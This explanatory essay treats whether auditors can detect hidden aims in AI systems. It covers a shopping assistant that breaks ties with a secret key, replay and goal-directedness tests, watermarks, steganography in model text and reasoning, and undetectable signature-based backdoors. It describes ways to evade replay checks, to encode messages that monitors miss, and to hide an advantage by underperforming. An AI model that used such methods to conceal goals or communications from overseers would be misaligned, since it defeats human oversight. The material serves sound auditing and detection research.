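The keyed policy works only when the AI has real discretion. If A is clearly better for a customer and the key selects B, the auditor can see that the recommendation is bad.

The honest policy may leave only partial discretion, for example by recommending A with probability 0.9 for some type of order. Christ and colleagues' method handles this by reading the output of F as a number u between 0 and 1 and choosing A if u is at most 0.9. To anyone without the key, u looks uniformly random, so A comes up 90% of the time, as it would under the honest policy.

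The key then leaves a fainter mark on each choice. A key-holder can check for it by scoring a choice of A as ln(1/u) and a choice of B as ln(1/(1 − u)). If the choices have nothing to do with the key, the scores average 1. If the assistant used the key, they average

1 + ln 2 × H,

where H is the entropy of the honest choice in bits, a measure of how uncertain it is. The average is 1.69 for a fair coin and 1.33 for a 90–10 choice. It is exactly 1 when the honest policy has only one acceptable answer, so a choice of that kind carries no trace of the key.

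The key must also be random and stay secret, and it must not affect anything the assistant does except how it breaks ties. The proof assumes the auditor has only black-box access, since the code might contain the key.

The remaining assumption is that no order comes up twice. Oregon State University's *Pseudorandom Functions* explains that the random function in the definition draws each answer when someone first asks for it and stores it, so a repeated query gets the same answer. The honest policy flips a new coin each time, so on repeated orders it no longer behaves like the codebreaker's box.

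An auditor can exploit this with a replay check. They reset the assistant, resubmit 20 ties it has already settled, and compare the new answers with the old ones. The keyed policy repeats all 20 answers, while the honest policy does so with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. The check takes almost no computation and requires no knowledge of F.

Researchers have used repetition in this way against real watermarks. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, examined a family of schemes that hold a long secret sequence and start reading it at a random position for each answer. The position settles every later choice of words. Any single answer has the same distribution as it would without the watermark, but a fixed prompt can produce only as many different texts as there are positions. With K positions and n queries, the expected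 number of different texts is

K × (1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ).

For K = 256, a thousand queries would produce about 251 different texts. A model without the watermark, asked a thousand times to continue "This is the story of", would be expected to produce a thousand. Gloaguen and colleagues needed only prompts and text answers for their tests, and they concluded that current watermarks are easier to detect than their designers had believed. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (2026) reports the extreme case, in which some schemes always produce exactly the same text for a fixed prompt. For watermarks that leave single answers undistorted, it recommends also testing with repeated prompts.

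A repeated answer shows that the assistant uses a fixed rule, but not what the rule is for. A developer might have an innocent reason to break ties the same way each time, such as making sure that a customer who reloads the page sees the same product.

A designer who expects the replay check can also get round it. Adding a counter to the input of F makes repeated orders come out differently, though this fails if the auditor's reset also restores the counter. Christ and colleagues instead have the model choose the opening words of each answer with real randomness. Once the model has measured enough randomness in the opening, it feeds the opening into F along with the position of each later choice. Two answers to the same prompt almost certainly open differently, so F receives different inputs. A key-holder can read the opening from the text and recompute F's outputs for the later choices.

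The shopping assistant could do the same with a few sentences of small talk before each recommendation. To catch it by replay, the auditor would need to control the assistant's internal coin flips, repeating the ones that produced the small talk while varying the later ones.

### Enough evidence, but not enough time

Suppose the auditor has guessed the whole design, including which function F the assistant uses, and lacks only the key. How many ties would the auditor need to see to identify the key?

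If wrong keys produce unrelated choices, each one fits a record of n ties with a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2¹²⁸ keys, so the expected number of wrong keys that fit is about 2¹²⁸⁻ⁿ. That is about 270 million after 100 ties and about one after 128. After 148 ties it is 2⁻²⁰, so the chance that any wrong key fits is about one in a million.

By the same calculation, a record of real coin flips would fit some key with a probability of at most one in a million. An auditor with unlimited computing time who found a key that fits 148 choices could therefore reject the hypothesis that the policy is honest, with a false-alarm rate far below the usual cut-offs.

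An auditor with limited time has to find the key first, and trying every key would take about ten trillion years. If there is no quicker attack on F, collecting more choices doesn't help, because the auditor has as many keys to try with a record of a million ties as with a record of 148. If the choices simply leaned towards A instead, a longer record would make the pattern easier to find as well as more certain.

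### Scoring the hidden goal

Can a measure of goal-directedness detect the keyed policy? MacDermott and colleagues' score for how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's choices, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), depends on which goal the auditor tries. For a policy π and a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome, it is

MEG_U(π) = max over q of E_π [ Σ ( log₂ q(d | s) − log₂(1/m) ) ].

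The sum runs over the policy's choices. For each choice, s is the circumstances, d is the option chosen and m is the number of options. E_π is the average over the behaviour of π. Each q is a model of how a system with the goal U might behave, and 1/m is the probability of the chosen option if all options were equally likely.

The models q cover every level of skill. For each average utility that a policy could reach, q is the most random policy that reaches it, which avoids building in assumptions beyond the goal itself. For a single choice, q has the form

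q(d | s) = exp(β U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β U(d′, s)),

where the sum runs over all options d′. At β = 0, q chooses at random. As β grows, q settles on the option with the highest utility. (A negative β describes a system that pursues the opposite of U, and MEG gives it the same credit.)

One possible utility function is 1 if the recommendation matches Fₖ(x) and 0 otherwise. The keyed policy matches in every tie, so the best model has an unlimited β and assigns probability 1 to each choice the policy makes. The score is log₂ 1 − log₂ ½ = 1 bit per tie, the highest possible with two options. This adds up to 1,000 bits over 1,000 ties, whereas the goal "serve the customer" scores zero on the same ties.

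Without the key, an auditor has to try other utility functions, and any that they can compute efficiently will score close to zero. We can see why by treating q as a betting strategy. In each tie, the gambler bets a share q(A | s) of its capital on A and the rest on B, at even odds. Its capital is then multiplied by 2q(d | s). MEG adds up the base-2 logarithms of these factors, so it equals the average logarithm of the gambler's final capital when it starts with 1.

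Suppose some efficiently computable utility scored just 0.01 bits per tie over 10,000 ties. The logarithm of the final capital would average 100. Since this logarithm can never exceed 10,000, the capital would have to reach 2⁵⁰ on at least 0.5% of the keyed policy's records. On coin flips, it reaches 2⁵⁰ with probability at most 2⁻⁵⁰. Checking whether the capital reached 2⁵⁰ would therefore be an efficient test with an advantage of about 0.005, far more than a good pseudorandom function allows.

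When the goal is unknown, a version of MEG takes the highest score over a whole class of utility functions. If the class includes "match Fₖ" for every 128-bit key, the correct value for the keyed policy is 1 bit per tie. MacDermott and colleagues' algorithm searches for this maximum by adjusting the utility's parameters in small steps that improve the prediction, and they note that in general it gives only a lower bound. For a good function F, a key with one wrong bit matches about half of the choices, like any other wrong key. No series of improving steps therefore leads to the key, and the algorithm would report almost zero.

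In a small experiment, this search found a goal narrower than the official one. MacDermott and colleagues used a grid world in which an agent walks along a cliff to reach a goal. As they widened the goal from one square to four, the agent's score for the official reward fell, because more policies did well on that reward. But its score for the best utility a neural network could find stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better. "Serve the customer and match Fₖ" is likewise a narrower version of "serve the customer", but the search cannot reach it by gradual improvement.

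### Is matching a key a goal?

Every behaviour is optimal for some goal, so the full score may mean little. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that if the class of utility functions is rich enough, every deterministic policy has the maximum score with respect to its own actions. They avoid this problem by scoring goals about other variables, such as where the mouse ends up, and mention penalties for complicated utility functions as an alternative.

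Restricting the variables doesn't exclude the keyed goal, because the auditor can restate it as a goal about which product leaves the warehouse for each order number, which is a consequence of the assistant's choices. But a goal that lists the right product for every order can be restated the same way, so the penalty for complexity has to distinguish it from the keyed goal.

Suppose the program for F and the key together take 10,000 bits. For a million ties, a goal that lists every choice takes a million bits, so the keyed goal is 990,000 bits shorter. By the counting argument for short programs, the probability that a record of coin flips could be described that briefly is at most 2⁻⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The keyed goal therefore isn't one of the trivial goals that fit any record. For 148 ties, the keyed goal would be much longer than the list, so those ties were good evidence only because the auditor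 had chosen F before looking at the record.

A harder objection is that the assistant merely follows a rule. "In a tie, output Fₖ(x)" is as short as "in a tie, try to match Fₖ(x)" and predicts the same choices. Orseau and colleagues described AlphaGo's network by its goal because the mechanical description was enormously longer, which is not the case here. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly points out that a high MEG score shows that behaviour is close to maximising some objective, but not that the objective is the system's own. The paper still considers MEG a reasonable answer to people who think that attributing goals is only a matter of interpretation, because the measure makes the interpretation explicit and ties it to named candidate objectives.

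We could look at what happens after a failure to tell following a rule from pursuing a goal. If something blocks the mouse's path to the cheese, a mouse that wants the cheese looks for a way round. Suppose the assistant recommends A for order 83,112 and the customer's page crashes. An assistant that only follows the rule has finished with the order, but one that pursues the match would bring the customer back to A, and would do the same for every tie. The crash acts as a replay check that the auditor didn't have to arrange. The persistence could reveal the pursuit, because an honest assistant has no reason to return to the same product when both are equally good.

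The keyed rule can also serve someone else's goal. A wholesaler who had the key and could see which order numbers were coming up would know which product the assistant will recommend in each tie, and could stock it in advance. The customers would lose nothing and A and B would sell equally well, but the wholesaler would save on storage. It seems most natural to say that the goal belongs to the wholesaler and that the assistant is a tool for it. This distinction matters little to an auditor who wants to know whether the assistant has been secretly working for someone.

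A beneficiary who acts on the key can also expose the scheme, because the proof covers only auditors who see nothing beyond the assistant's behaviour. If the wholesaler's deliveries correctly anticipate 20 ties in a row, an auditor who compares the delivery notes with the log will find a match that had a one-in-a-million probability of happening by chance. The wholesaler can use the key safely only where the auditor isn't looking, or so rarely that the matches could be luck.

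### Why measurable effects cannot stay hidden

The seller of A would probably prefer a policy that simply increased sales, but the proof that a bounded auditor can't detect the keyed policy also shows that the policy can't increase sales.

Let S be any score between 0 and 1 that an efficient program can compute from the assistant's record, such as the share of ties in which it recommended A. A test that computes S and then outputs "yes" with probability S has an overall probability of "yes" equal to the average of S. The average scores under the keyed and honest policies therefore differ by the test's advantage, which is negligible. The score can be as complicated as efficient computation allows, and it can cover many orders at once.

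Designers of watermarks welcome this result because it guarantees quality. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of watermarking for AI-generated content, state that an undetectable watermark cannot lower any efficiently computable measure of quality, because the measure could then be used to detect the watermark. *Baselines for Identifying Watermarked Large Language Models* (2023) draws the same conclusion for any measure of quality that someone could perceive, but adds that none of the existing watermarks it discusses meets this standard.

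The result also implies that if an aim noticeably changes some efficiently computable score on ordinary inputs, an efficient test can detect it, however cleverly the designer uses cryptography. For example, such a test can distinguish an assistant that picks A in 51% of ties from an honest one that picks A in 50%.

The number of samples this takes is easy to calculate if the auditor knows the honest average. Suppose the aim raises a score by 0.01, and the auditor sets a threshold halfway, 0.005 above the honest average. Hoeffding's inequality says that the mean of n independent scores between 0 and 1 lands t or more above its expected value with a probability of at most exp(−2nt²), and the same bound holds below it. To keep both kinds of error at 5%, the auditor needs

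n = ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 0.005²) ≈ 60,000.

This is enough for any score in that range. For a yes-or-no score like "recommended A", the normal approximation gives about 27,000 samples. If the auditor has to estimate the honest average from a clean copy of the assistant, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 120,000 samples from each of the two, the copy and the assistant being audited. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many samples.

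A small lean can therefore escape notice without any cryptography if the record is short. In 1,000 ties, a lean of one percentage point brings A about 10 extra sales, while chance alone typically moves the count by about 16. By the normal approximation, an auditor who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss can detect a lean once it reaches about 1.6 × √n extra sales in n ties. That is 52 sales in 1,000 ties (5.2%), but only about 1,600 in a million (0.16%). The gain the seller can hide grows only as the square root of the number of ties, so it becomes a shrinking share of the sales.

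### What can still escape

The limit applies only to scores that the auditor can compute without the key. Christ and colleagues likewise guarantee that their watermark leaves the quality of the text unchanged only if the definition of quality does not depend on the key. The wholesaler's savings do depend on the key, and so does a message that the assistant spells out in its choices for someone who has the key.

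Effects on very rare inputs barely change an average. If the assistant betrays the customer in one order out of a billion, the average of any score between 0 and 1 shifts by at most 10⁻⁹ over ordinary orders. A sample of 60,000 orders has a 0.006% chance of including a betrayal, and the auditor would need about three billion orders for a 95% chance of including one. This rarity doesn't make the betrayal safe to ignore if someone knows which orders trigger it and can place one whenever they like, as with a backdoor.

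The auditor can't compute some scores because they take too long or depend on events that haven't happened yet, such as whether customers still trust the shop in ten years. Others are easy to compute, but nobody thinks of them. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an image generator whose watermark makes it produce only pictures of dogs. Each picture may be excellent, so the auditor has to look at many together to notice that they all show dogs. MEG can also give a misleadingly low score if a policy strongly pursues a variable that the auditor didn't think to measure. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't necessarily mean it is absent.

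The amount of data an auditor needs grows slowly with the number of scores tested, because the same samples can be used for every score. Checking one score for a shift of 0.01 takes about 60,000 samples. Checking a million scores takes about 170,000, even with the cut-off tightened to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%. The difficulty is making sure that the right score is among those tested.

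All these calculations also assume that the auditor has a reference distribution, which describes how the system would behave if nothing were hidden. For exact ties, we could stipulate a fair coin. The formal definition of an undetectable watermark provides a similar reference by letting the tester query the original model alongside the suspect one. But an auditor of a company's newest system often has no clean version to compare it with, and real products are rarely exactly equal. If an honest assistant might reasonably recommend A in anywhere from 48% to 53% of close cases, then a rate of 51% is no evidence of a hidden aim. With more samples, the auditor could measure the rate more precisely but still wouldn't know what it should have been.

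## What can be hidden in the text a language model writes?

A shopping assistant that breaks ties with a secret key could also encode a message in its choices, one bit per tie. A language model makes choices like these in almost every sentence.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and a program called the sampler draws one at random according to those probabilities. After "The parcel", the model might give "arrived" and "came" a probability of ½ each. Either word is acceptable, and the sampler uses a random number to choose between them. A finished text therefore contains the results of many random choices that its subject doesn't determine.

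A well-encrypted message is computationally indistinguishable from coin flips. If encrypted bits replaced the sampler's random numbers, a reader without the key would notice no difference, but a reader with the key might be able to recover the message. Steganography hides a message's existence inside ordinary-looking content, whereas encryption alone hides only what the message says.

### The prisoners' problem

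Gustavus Simmons described the problem in 1983 with a story about two prisoners, which Hopper, von Ahn and Langford retell in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2009). Alice and Bob want to plan an escape, but the warden reads every message between them and will put both in solitary confinement if any of it looks like a code. They need to hide the plan in messages that look like ordinary conversation. In an AI audit, the warden is the auditor, and the prisoners could be two AI systems, or one system and a person outside.

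There are two standard definitions of "look like ordinary conversation". Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, first presented in 1998, treats the warden's task as a statistical test. Let P_C(x) be the probability of x as an innocent message, and P_S(x) its probability when the sender is hiding something. Cachin measures security by the relative entropy

D = Σ P_C(x) log₂(P_C(x) / P_S(x)),

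where the sum runs over all possible messages x. If the two distributions are identical, D is zero and the system is perfectly secure, so even a warden with unlimited computing time can only guess.

A small D also limits the warden, because no test can have an advantage above about √(0.35 × D). Suppose innocent letters use "big" and "large" equally often, but letters with a hidden message use "big" 56% of the time. For one such word, D is about 0.0105 bits and the largest possible advantage is 0.06. For 100 independent words, D is 100 times as large and the limit rises to 0.6. A slightly imperfect system may therefore be safe for a short note but not for a long correspondence.

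Perfect security also requires a long key. Suppose the warden has tricked Alice into passing on a random message much longer than her key. With unlimited time, the warden could decode a letter with every possible key and look for this message, just as an auditor with unlimited time could find the key behind a record of ties. A short key can therefore protect a long message only from wardens with limited time. Watermarks have the same limitation, so Zhao and colleagues define undetectability only for efficient testers.

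Hopper and colleagues, who first announced their definition of security in 2002, limit the warden's computing time. The warden submits messages to a box, which either hides each one in a text, using a random key, or ignores it and returns an innocent text of the same length. The system is secure if no efficient warden can tell which the box is doing with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. The warden knows how the system works, has the whole earlier correspondence, and can look up the probability of any innocent text, but doesn't know the key.

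Their definition also covers the order of messages. Cachin's construction relies on all orderings being equally likely, but internet data packets, for example, are numbered consecutively. If Alice sent only odd-numbered packets, each would look normal, but the sequence would reveal that she was hiding something. Hopper and colleagues therefore describe innocent communication as a probability distribution over entire sequences of messages.

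They prove that secure steganography is possible if and only if one-way functions exist and the sender can draw samples of innocent communication. Their security proof works like the one for the keyed policy, because with a truly random function the system's texts would have exactly the same distribution as innocent ones. Sampling is necessary because a sender who can hide messages undetectably can produce innocent-looking text by hiding random ones.

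Hopper and colleagues warn that their proofs require perfect samples, which a human writer may be unable to supply. Someone asked to continue the same letter twice will remember the first attempt, so the two samples won't be independent. A language model comes much closer to supplying perfect samples, because whoever runs it can return to any point in a text and sample again.

Both definitions describe a warden who only reads messages. Postal censors in the Second World War also altered them, crossing out long strings of digits and deleting innocent-looking sentences at random. Similarly, an auditor who runs the model can intervene by replacing the sampler's random numbers.

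### How much a text can carry

If a hidden message must leave the distribution of the text unchanged, it can carry no more information than the choices themselves contain. For a choice between options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, this is the entropy

H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1 / pᵢ).

A choice between two equally likely words has an entropy of 1 bit. If one word has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.47 bits, and at 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.08 bits. If the model gives the next word a probability of 1, the entropy is zero and the word can't carry any hidden data. A 500-word answer with an average of one bit per word could hide at most 500 bits, enough for three 128-bit keys.

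These figures are averages, and to approach them a sender must use more text whenever the choices turn out to be predictable. Hopper and colleagues prove a stricter limit for a sender who must always fit a fixed number of bits into a text of fixed length. The limit depends on the probability of the most likely text.

A text made of ten independent choices, each between a common word with probability 90% and a rare one with probability 10%, has 4.7 bits of entropy. The most likely text uses the common word all ten times, which happens in 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of innocent texts. If the sender tries to hide three bits, there are eight possible messages, and for any given key the most likely text can decode to only one of them. Averaged over the eight messages, the sender can therefore produce that text at most 12.5% of the time, so for at least one message the rate must be 12.5% or lower. A warden who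 keeps submitting that message will see the difference between this rate and 35%. Avoiding this test limits the hidden message to log₂(1/0.35) ≈ 1.5 bits, so a one-bit message is safe from it, but a message of two or three bits is not.

Hopper and colleagues show that a sender who can sample innocent messages but doesn't know their probabilities needs at least about 2ᵇ samples to hide b bits at a time with any general-purpose system. Hiding 20 bits at once therefore takes at least about a million samples. This limit doesn't apply to a program that runs a language model, because the model computes the probability of every next token.

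### Watermarks as messages to a key-holder

A watermark is a hidden message whose only content is that the text came from a particular model, and the company behind the model can openly announce that it uses one. Christ and colleagues observe that applying Hopper and colleagues' definition of security to watermarks gives their own definition of undetectability.

Their watermark also guarantees completeness and soundness. Completeness means that someone with the key will almost always recognise a text from the model if the model used enough randomness in writing it. The detector needs only an extract of the text, not the prompt. Soundness means that a text written without any knowledge of the key has a negligible chance of triggering the detector. Soundness matters to students because heuristic detectors have led to false accusations, more often against people who aren't native English speakers.

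The amount of randomness used to generate a particular text can differ greatly from the average for its prompt. Suppose a model responds to a request with a fixed one-line refusal half the time, and otherwise with an essay whose wording has an entropy of 400 bits. The average entropy of the response is 1 + ½ × 400 = 201 bits, but the refusal has only one possible wording and can't carry a watermark. Christ and colleagues therefore use the empirical entropy of the particular text, log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that the model would write exactly that text. The refusal has p = ½, so its empirical entropy is 1 bit.

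Earlier steganographic systems usually relied on the assumption that innocent messages contained enough entropy. A tester of a language model can break this assumption by asking a question with only one possible answer. Christ and colleagues' system doesn't need the assumption, because it can read the model's probabilities and never starts marking an answer that contains too little entropy.

Christ and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that no undetectable watermark can withstand every attempt to remove it. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) constructs undetectable watermarks that survive some changes to the text. These watermarks use codes that look random without the key but let a key-holder correct errors.

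### When nobody knows what innocent text looks like

Hopper and colleagues' warden can look up how likely each message would be if it hid nothing. A reference distribution like this exists for a watermark, because the company has the model without the watermark. There may be no comparable distribution for the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) explain why an auditor would struggle to collect samples of innocent reasoning. The auditor would first have to know which reasoning is innocent, which is what they are trying to find out. Samples from another model may not help, since normal reasoning differs a lot between models and training methods.

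Auditors have often asked another language model whether a piece of reasoning looks illegible or suspicious. This check can miss hidden content that looks entirely normal, and it can flag strange wording that is only a harmless leftover of training. OpenAI's o3 has produced reasoning with odd words in it, and Anwar and colleagues consider it unclear whether these were a code.

### Comparing two readers

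Anwar and colleagues propose measuring what readers can do with a text rather than how it looks. The auditor chooses two readers and a task with known answers. One reader, the receiver, may know the code. The other, the sentinel, is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't.

For each reader, the usable information I in a text is the reader's best average score on the task with the text, minus its best average score without it. A text can contain a great deal of information in the usual sense and have no usable information for a particular reader, for example because it is in a language the reader doesn't know. The steganographic gap is

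Δ = I_receiver − I_sentinel,

and the normalised gap is Δ / I_receiver, the share of the receiver's benefit that the sentinel misses. Suppose both readers answer 50% of the questions correctly without the text. With the text, the receiver gets 90% right and the sentinel 60%. The usable information is 40 points for the receiver and 10 for the sentinel, so the gap is 30 points and the normalised gap is 0.75.

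This doesn't contradict the theorem of Hopper and colleagues, because their warden sees only the texts, while the auditor here can also observe a reader who has the key. When a model writes reasoning for its own use, the model is that reader, so the auditor can test it directly. The auditor can't do this when the intended reader is a stranger on the internet.

Current models aren't good enough at steganography to provide natural test cases, so Anwar and colleagues created artificial ones. In the first experiment, the receiver saw its own reasoning about school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and sequences of coin flips. The sentinel saw the same reasoning with a varying share of the words in a simple cipher. When the two were copies of the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were in cipher to 1 when all of them were. This mainly confirms that the measure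 works, since the researchers had created the difference it detected. With a weaker sentinel, the gap was negative when few words were in cipher, because the sentinel needed the reasoning more than the receiver did.

In the second experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained three versions of a model to track a coin through a series of flips. One reasoned in plain language, one used two codewords for heads and tails, and one used four. With the four-codeword model as the receiver, the normalised gap was 0.92 for the plain-language sentinel and 0.29 for the two-codeword sentinel. When the receiver and sentinel were the same model, the gap was close to zero.

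The number of unfamiliar codewords doesn't predict the gap, so a sentinel's ability to decode has to be tested. The gap was 0.70 when the plain-language model read the two-codeword model and 0.29 when the two-codeword model read the four-codeword model, although two codewords were unfamiliar in both cases.

In a third experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to reason in a cipher while writing programs with a backdoor, a hidden function that one secret input activates. The auditor had to recover that input from the reasoning. As training examples increased from 2,000 to 6,000, the gap widened for every sentinel. The gap was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than on the newer GPT-5, perhaps because similar codes come easily to related models, or because the newer model has stricter safeguards.

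When Anwar and colleagues made the sentinel reason for longer about the two-codeword texts, the gap shrank, and the sentinel more often worked out explicitly what the codewords meant. They also trained a model to paraphrase the four-codeword texts so that the sentinel could use them, while keeping the receiver's answers the same, and this almost eliminated the gap. These codes were simple enough to guess from context, so the results don't show that longer reasoning would help against a message encrypted with a random 128-bit key.

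### What the gap can miss

The gap depends on the auditor's task. Anwar and colleagues added remarks to some of the model's reasoning, saying that it was being tested, and then applied a cipher that changed letters but not numbers. A sentinel that had to predict the answer to the original problem did almost as well as the receiver, because the numbers were still readable. A sentinel that had to detect the remarks did much worse, so the gap for this task grew sharply. An auditor who tried only the first task would have concluded that the text hid nothing.

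A text can also be harmful without a gap. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications, then accepted or rejected them from the summaries alone. In the training data, every English applicant was rejected and every Welsh one accepted. The model learned to pass on this discrimination in a form any capable model could read, describing English applicants in a negative tone and Welsh ones in a positive tone without mentioning nationality. An untrained sentinel predicted the decisions from the summaries with 88% accuracy, the same as the receiver, and gained more than the receiver did from reading them, so the gap was negative.

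The size of the gap depends on how useful the hidden information is for the task, so a single bit that settles an important decision can produce a large gap, while a long message that doesn't affect the task produces none. The auditor will also measure no gap if the receiver acts on the message only after the test is over.

A receiver that detects the test could deliberately do badly to hide its advantage. Anwar and colleagues argue that this would be difficult to do well, because a receiver that completely ignored its own reasoning would look suspicious, and matching the sentinel's score would require information about the sentinel's ability. A genuine gap doesn't prove that anyone intended to hide something, because the sentinel may be less capable than the receiver. That explanation becomes less likely if the gap persists with several stronger sentinels.

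According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic is the only leading AI company that has publicly reported tests for encoded reasoning. Its researchers paraphrase a model's reasoning, train one copy of the underlying base model on the original texts and another on the paraphrases, and compare the results. If the copy trained on the originals does better, the wording may have carried hidden information. But the test can raise a false alarm if paraphrasing removes legitimate reasoning steps, and it can fail to detect a code if the paraphrases preserve it or the base model doesn't learn it from the examples.

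### Looking for the message inside the model

A model that itself encodes a message has to represent the message somewhere in its internal activity. An auditor with white-box access can look for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that makes predictions from a weighted sum of the model's internal values.

In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) fine-tuned language models (trained them further) to leak secrets. Each prompt contained a four-letter secret, and the model learned to encode it in the wording of a fluent response. Probes on the later layers recovered the secret with up to 33% higher accuracy in the fine-tuned models than in the original ones. The signal remained in those layers even when a reader without the key couldn't decode the secret from the text.

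Statistics of the text were less useful because any fine-tuning changes how a model writes. Westphal and colleagues prove that a model can hide large amounts of data while changing its output no more than ordinary fine-tuning would.

The researchers knew which secrets to look for, so they could train their probes on correct answers, and they had the original model for comparison. An auditor might lack these advantages. A probe also can't find a message that the network never represents. If someone hides the message by changing the sampler, the network computes probabilities as usual, and the auditor would have to examine the sampler's code.

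### What models do when asked to hide a message

Current models can reason in simple codes when told to, but Anwar and colleagues report that this ability declines as the codes become more complex. They describe these models' steganographic abilities as only beginning to develop.

*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,200 responses from Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which are smaller than their makers' most capable models. The researchers gave each model a message, one of six encoding rules and an ordinary task such as travel advice, and asked it to hide the message in its response. The model then tried to decode its own text. A separate program, given the original message, checked whether the text contained it.

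In 168 cases the program could reconstruct the message but the model couldn't. A test that counts only successful decoding by the model would record these as failures to hide anything. In 706 responses, the program found the message in patterns that the instructions hadn't specified. Gemini produced 675 of these (28% of its responses), Claude 23 and GPT 8. The same checks found no matches in 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages, so coincidence is unlikely.

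Successful decoding can also be misleading. When Tailor and colleagues changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts, Gemini returned the original message 44 times and the changed one four times. Gemini may have filled in a plausible word from partial evidence.

These models were following instructions to hide something, so the counts don't measure how often a model would do it unprompted. They also don't measure how often an auditor would notice, because the checking program had every message in advance, and Tailor and colleagues added the checks for unexpected patterns after studying the responses.

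## What do the theorems on undetectable backdoors prove?

When a shopping assistant breaks ties with a secret key, an auditor can see its choices, even if they look random. An auditor who tests ordinary inputs may never see a backdoor, which is a hidden change in a model's behaviour that takes effect only on rare inputs, called triggers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in any classifier from every efficient tester with black-box access. For two simple kinds of network, the trainer can also hide it from efficient testers who read all the weights. Both results rest on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard to compute.

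### The bank and the loan classifier

In the paper's example, a bank pays a company called Snoogle to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. Each application lists the customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has held back and finds it as accurate as Snoogle promised.

But Snoogle has planted a backdoor and kept the key. With the key, it can compute a small change to any application that will make the classifier approve it, such as altering the last few digits of the amount. It can then sell customers a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them what to change.

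The formal definition compares two training procedures. The honest one, Train, learns from the bank's data and returns a classifier. The dishonest one, Backdoor, returns a classifier h and a key. A further procedure, Activate, uses the key to turn any application x into an application x′ that is close to x and gets the opposite decision:

h(x′) = −h(x),

where +1 means "approve" and −1 means "reject". "Close" can mean that few entries change or that the total change is small.

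The backdoor is undetectable if the classifiers that Backdoor returns are computationally indistinguishable from those that Train returns. Train therefore supplies the reference distribution, so a claim of undetectability is meaningful only if it specifies the honest algorithm.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if testers who can only query the classifier can't tell a backdoored classifier from a clean one. It is white-box undetectable if they still can't when they also see every weight.

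Goldwasser and colleagues also define non-replicability, which concerns people who have seen the backdoor in use. An employee of the bank might collect hundreds of original applications with their cleaned versions and try to learn how to use the backdoor. The backdoor is non-replicable if these examples give the employee at most negligible help in fooling the classifier on a new application, even if the employee chose which applications Snoogle cleaned. The definition covers only the help the examples give because many classifiers have natural weak spots that anyone can find without them.

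### A trigger that nobody can forge

The black-box result uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, the holder of a secret signing key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the public verification key can check it. Without the signing key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature for a new message, even when given signatures on many other messages of its choice.

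Snoogle's classifier contains the verification key and checks whether unimportant digits of the application form a valid signature of the rest. If they do, the classifier gives the decision Snoogle wants. Otherwise it gives the same decision as the original classifier.

If an efficient tester found an application on which the two classifiers disagree, that application would contain a valid signature, so the tester would have forged one. Forgery is infeasible, so the tester has only a negligible chance of finding such an application. The argument works for every classifier and every training method. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, because any one-way function is enough to build a signature scheme.

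Non-replicability follows in the same way. The employee sees one more signed message with each cleaned application, but a secure signature scheme resists forgery even by someone who has seen many signed messages.

An auditor with white-box access still couldn't find a triggering application, but wouldn't need to, because they could read the signature check in the network. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Choi and Wu, 2026), notes of a lecture by Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, makes this point. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to write the check as a four-layer network that looks more like an ordinary trained one, but they don't prove that an auditor couldn't recognise it.

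Further training on the bank's own data usually wouldn't remove the backdoor. Gradient descent changes each weight according to how much a tiny change in it would affect the error. On ordinary applications the signature check always returns "no", and in most natural designs a tiny change in its weights doesn't alter that answer, so training leaves those weights as they are.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can freeze any network completely by running three copies of it and taking a majority vote. Changing a single weight in the copies affects at most one vote, and the vote tolerates small changes to its own weights. Every gradient is therefore zero, so further training can't remove the backdoor. But a bank that tried to train the network would find it odd that nothing changed.

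### Why triggers must be rare

Let p be the probability that an ordinary application triggers the signature backdoor. An auditor with both classifiers who draws an ordinary application and compares the two decisions will find a disagreement with probability p. This procedure is efficient, and no efficient procedure finds a disagreement with more than negligible probability, so p must be negligible.

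Like the keyed policy, every undetectable backdoor leaves efficiently computable scores almost unchanged. One such score is the error rate on old applications whose correct decisions are known, so the average error rates under Backdoor and Train can differ only by a negligible amount.

Goldwasser and colleagues introduce their construction with a simpler trigger, a checksum. It consists of n yes-or-no conditions on separate parts of the input. If the checksum is chosen at random, an input meets all n conditions with probability 2⁻ⁿ. At n = 128, an auditor who tested a billion inputs per second would need about 10²² years on average to find one that activates the backdoor.

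Yet every application is close to one that triggers the backdoor. If 128 bits of the application determine whether the conditions hold, each application has 2¹²⁸ variants that differ only in those bits, and one of them triggers the backdoor. The key-holder can compute that variant directly, while anyone else has to search for it.

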